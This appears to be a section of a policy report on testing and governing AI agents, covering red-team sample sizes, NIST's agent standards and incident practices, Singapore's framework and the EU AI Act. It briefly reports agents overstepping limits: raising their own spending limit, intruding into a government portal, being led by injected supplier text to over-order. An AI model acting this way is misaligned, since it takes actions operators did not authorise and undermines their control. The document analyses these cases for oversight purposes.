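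A shared benchmark would be difficult to make reliable. The result depends on the attacker, which is one way that Anthropic and OpenAI could rank GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna in opposite orders. Developers can also train on a public test, deliberately or not, until a good score no longer predicts much. Keeping the questions secret reduces this risk, and NIST started a testbed in July 2026 that evaluates models on withheld data, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. But the testbed measures models, while the manufacturer needs to know about an agent with its own mailbox, contracts and ordering system, and no outside body can test every such combination.

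The manufacturer can test its own, but a short test proves less than it seems to. If an attack has the same chance *p* of succeeding on each of *n* independent attempts, the chance that none succeeds is:

**(1 − p)ⁿ**

If attacks succeed 14% of the time, the chance that 20 attempts all fail is about 5%. A tester who sees 20 out of 20 attacks fail can therefore rule out only success rates above 14%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 attacks, all of which must fail, and the result still covers only the kinds of attack the tester thought of.

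Controls outside the model are much easier to check because they should work the same way every time. An administrator can ask the agent to place a $600 order and see whether the policy engine blocks it, disable the agent's identity and time how long its access lasts, or pick an order from last month and try to reconstruct it from the log. A company of any size can do this in a day. It should repeat the checks after each update, since a vendor's change may undo a setting without anyone noticing.

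### NIST's initiative

NIST's work on agents comes under its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), announced on 17 February. Through the initiative, NIST helps industry write technical standards, supports open protocols for agents, and researches agent identity and security evaluation. One stated purpose of the evaluations is to let consumers compare products, which is close to what Anthropic asked for.

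The guidelines are voluntary. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* says the initiative turns agent risk into "a regulatory compliance obligation". That overstates its legal force, because NIST coordinates standards and does not fine anyone for ignoring them. The article is more convincing when it predicts that the guidance may become a de facto standard without being binding.

NIST has added two documents since the start of October. One contains the ten tenets for agent identity. The other, which NIST published on 16 October with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, sets out ten practices for handling incidents in which agents escape their operators' control. These practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, but can also apply to deployers.

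The October practices partly meet Anthropic's request for new terms. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's explicit or implied policies, controls or security measures. It differs from an ordinary cybersecurity incident in that the system is the source rather than the target.

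The definition leaves out prompt injection because the agencies treat an action that an attacker induced as instructed. If the purchasing agent raises its own spending limit to finish a task, that is a control incident, but if a supplier's hidden text makes it order ten thousand bearings, that is not primarily one. The manufacturer may not know which happened until it investigates, so it should respond to both in the same way at first.

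Several of the practices would make claims about agents easier to check. Organisations should use independent external auditors, have people verify key facts, and cross-check findings with models from outside the family that caused the incident. Before restarting an agent, they should confirm that the shutdown controls work, for example by replaying the incident to see whether the strengthened controls would have caught it. National Law Review expects these practices to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, and the definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. A voluntary practice could gain some legal weight that way, but only after harm had occurred and someone had sued.

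### Singapore's framework

Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI at Davos on 22 January 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's digital development ministry (MDDI), describes it as guidance for organisations on deploying agents responsibly, with humans ultimately accountable. The framework is addressed to deployers and creates no new legal duty. Vendors' documents also assign most of the work to deployers.

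Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority revised the framework on 20 May, less than four months after the launch. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the new version reflects industry feedback and includes case studies of organisations that have used it. The case studies cover multi-agent systems, third-party agents, and automation bias, people's tendency to accept what a machine proposes. A case study can show a small company what an accountable human does day to day, which a principle does not. But organisations that volunteer for case studies are probably better prepared than most, so the cases are not evidence of how most deployers behave.

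### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding, but its strictest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in employment, education, essential services, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, as well as AI in certain regulated products.

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, resist automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. OpenAI took 54 days to discover its agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal, so logs kept for six months would still have contained the evidence.

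A deployer can also acquire a provider's duties. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that an organisation may become a provider by creating an agent for a high-risk purpose, such as sifting CVs, even if it did not develop the underlying model. It also becomes a provider if it puts its own brand on another company's high-risk system. In either case, it must assess the system's risks, write technical documentation, declare that the system conforms to the rules and register it in an EU database.

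An agent that buys bearings is probably not high-risk. If the manufacturer also had it assess the buyers' performance from their approval times, it would come close to the high-risk category for employment. Having a manager confirm each assessment would not help, because human involvement does not remove high-risk status under the Commission's draft guidelines, as summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. The guidelines also treat agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose as one system, so a company can't avoid the rules by dividing the work among them.

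These duties are not yet in force. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most of the listed uses, including employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The first date still stood at the end of November 2026, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). The technical standards are also late. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply, but in May 2026 only three of the standards had reached public consultation, and most were still in preparation.

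Rules for the developers of general-purpose models are further along. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over them in August 2026, and in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A code of practice for these developers also covers responsibility inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, explains that a developer must assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. It must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Microsoft's documentation requires a sponsor for each agent but has no comparable rule about the time or resources a sponsor needs.

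### Whether voluntary principles are enough

The best argument for voluntary principles is that nobody yet knows which controls work best. Anthropic made an automated check the default in Claude Code after finding that people approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. A law requiring a person to confirm every action would have locked in the weaker method. Singapore could rewrite its guidance in four months, whereas the EU had to move the date it had set for its duties. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet its tenets, so nobody could fulfil a legal duty to meet them now.

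Vendors have weak incentives to follow voluntary principles when customers can't see the result. A vendor that publishes a poor test score may lose business to one that publishes nothing. A vendor that spends money on safety may get little in return, because customers can't pay more for the safer product if they can't tell which it is. Some of the people whom agents harm, like the gym member who lost a place on a waiting list, aren't the vendor's customers. Staufer and colleagues conclude from the gaps in their index that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed.

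These arguments are partly about different rules. Uncertainty about the best controls is a reason not to prescribe them, but a poor reason to let developers withhold their test results. If anything, it makes the results more valuable. A government could require developers to test each agent by a common method, publish the results and report serious incidents, while leaving them free to choose how they improve their scores. But small developers would find the tests expensive, companies would tune their products to the test, and detailed results might help attackers choose a target. Someone would also have to settle on the method first. In May, Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Five Eyes agencies had advised keeping agents on low-risk tasks until evaluation methods mature, which suggests that they did not think the methods were ready.

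Until such a rule exists, a deployer can best get information before it signs a contract. National Law Review advises companies to review the terms on incident notice, cooperation, confidentiality and compensation in their contracts with model developers. The manufacturer could also ask for test results for the agent it is buying and for permission to run its own attacks. A company with four buyers won't persuade Microsoft or OpenAI to rewrite their terms, but it can choose the vendor that has published more.
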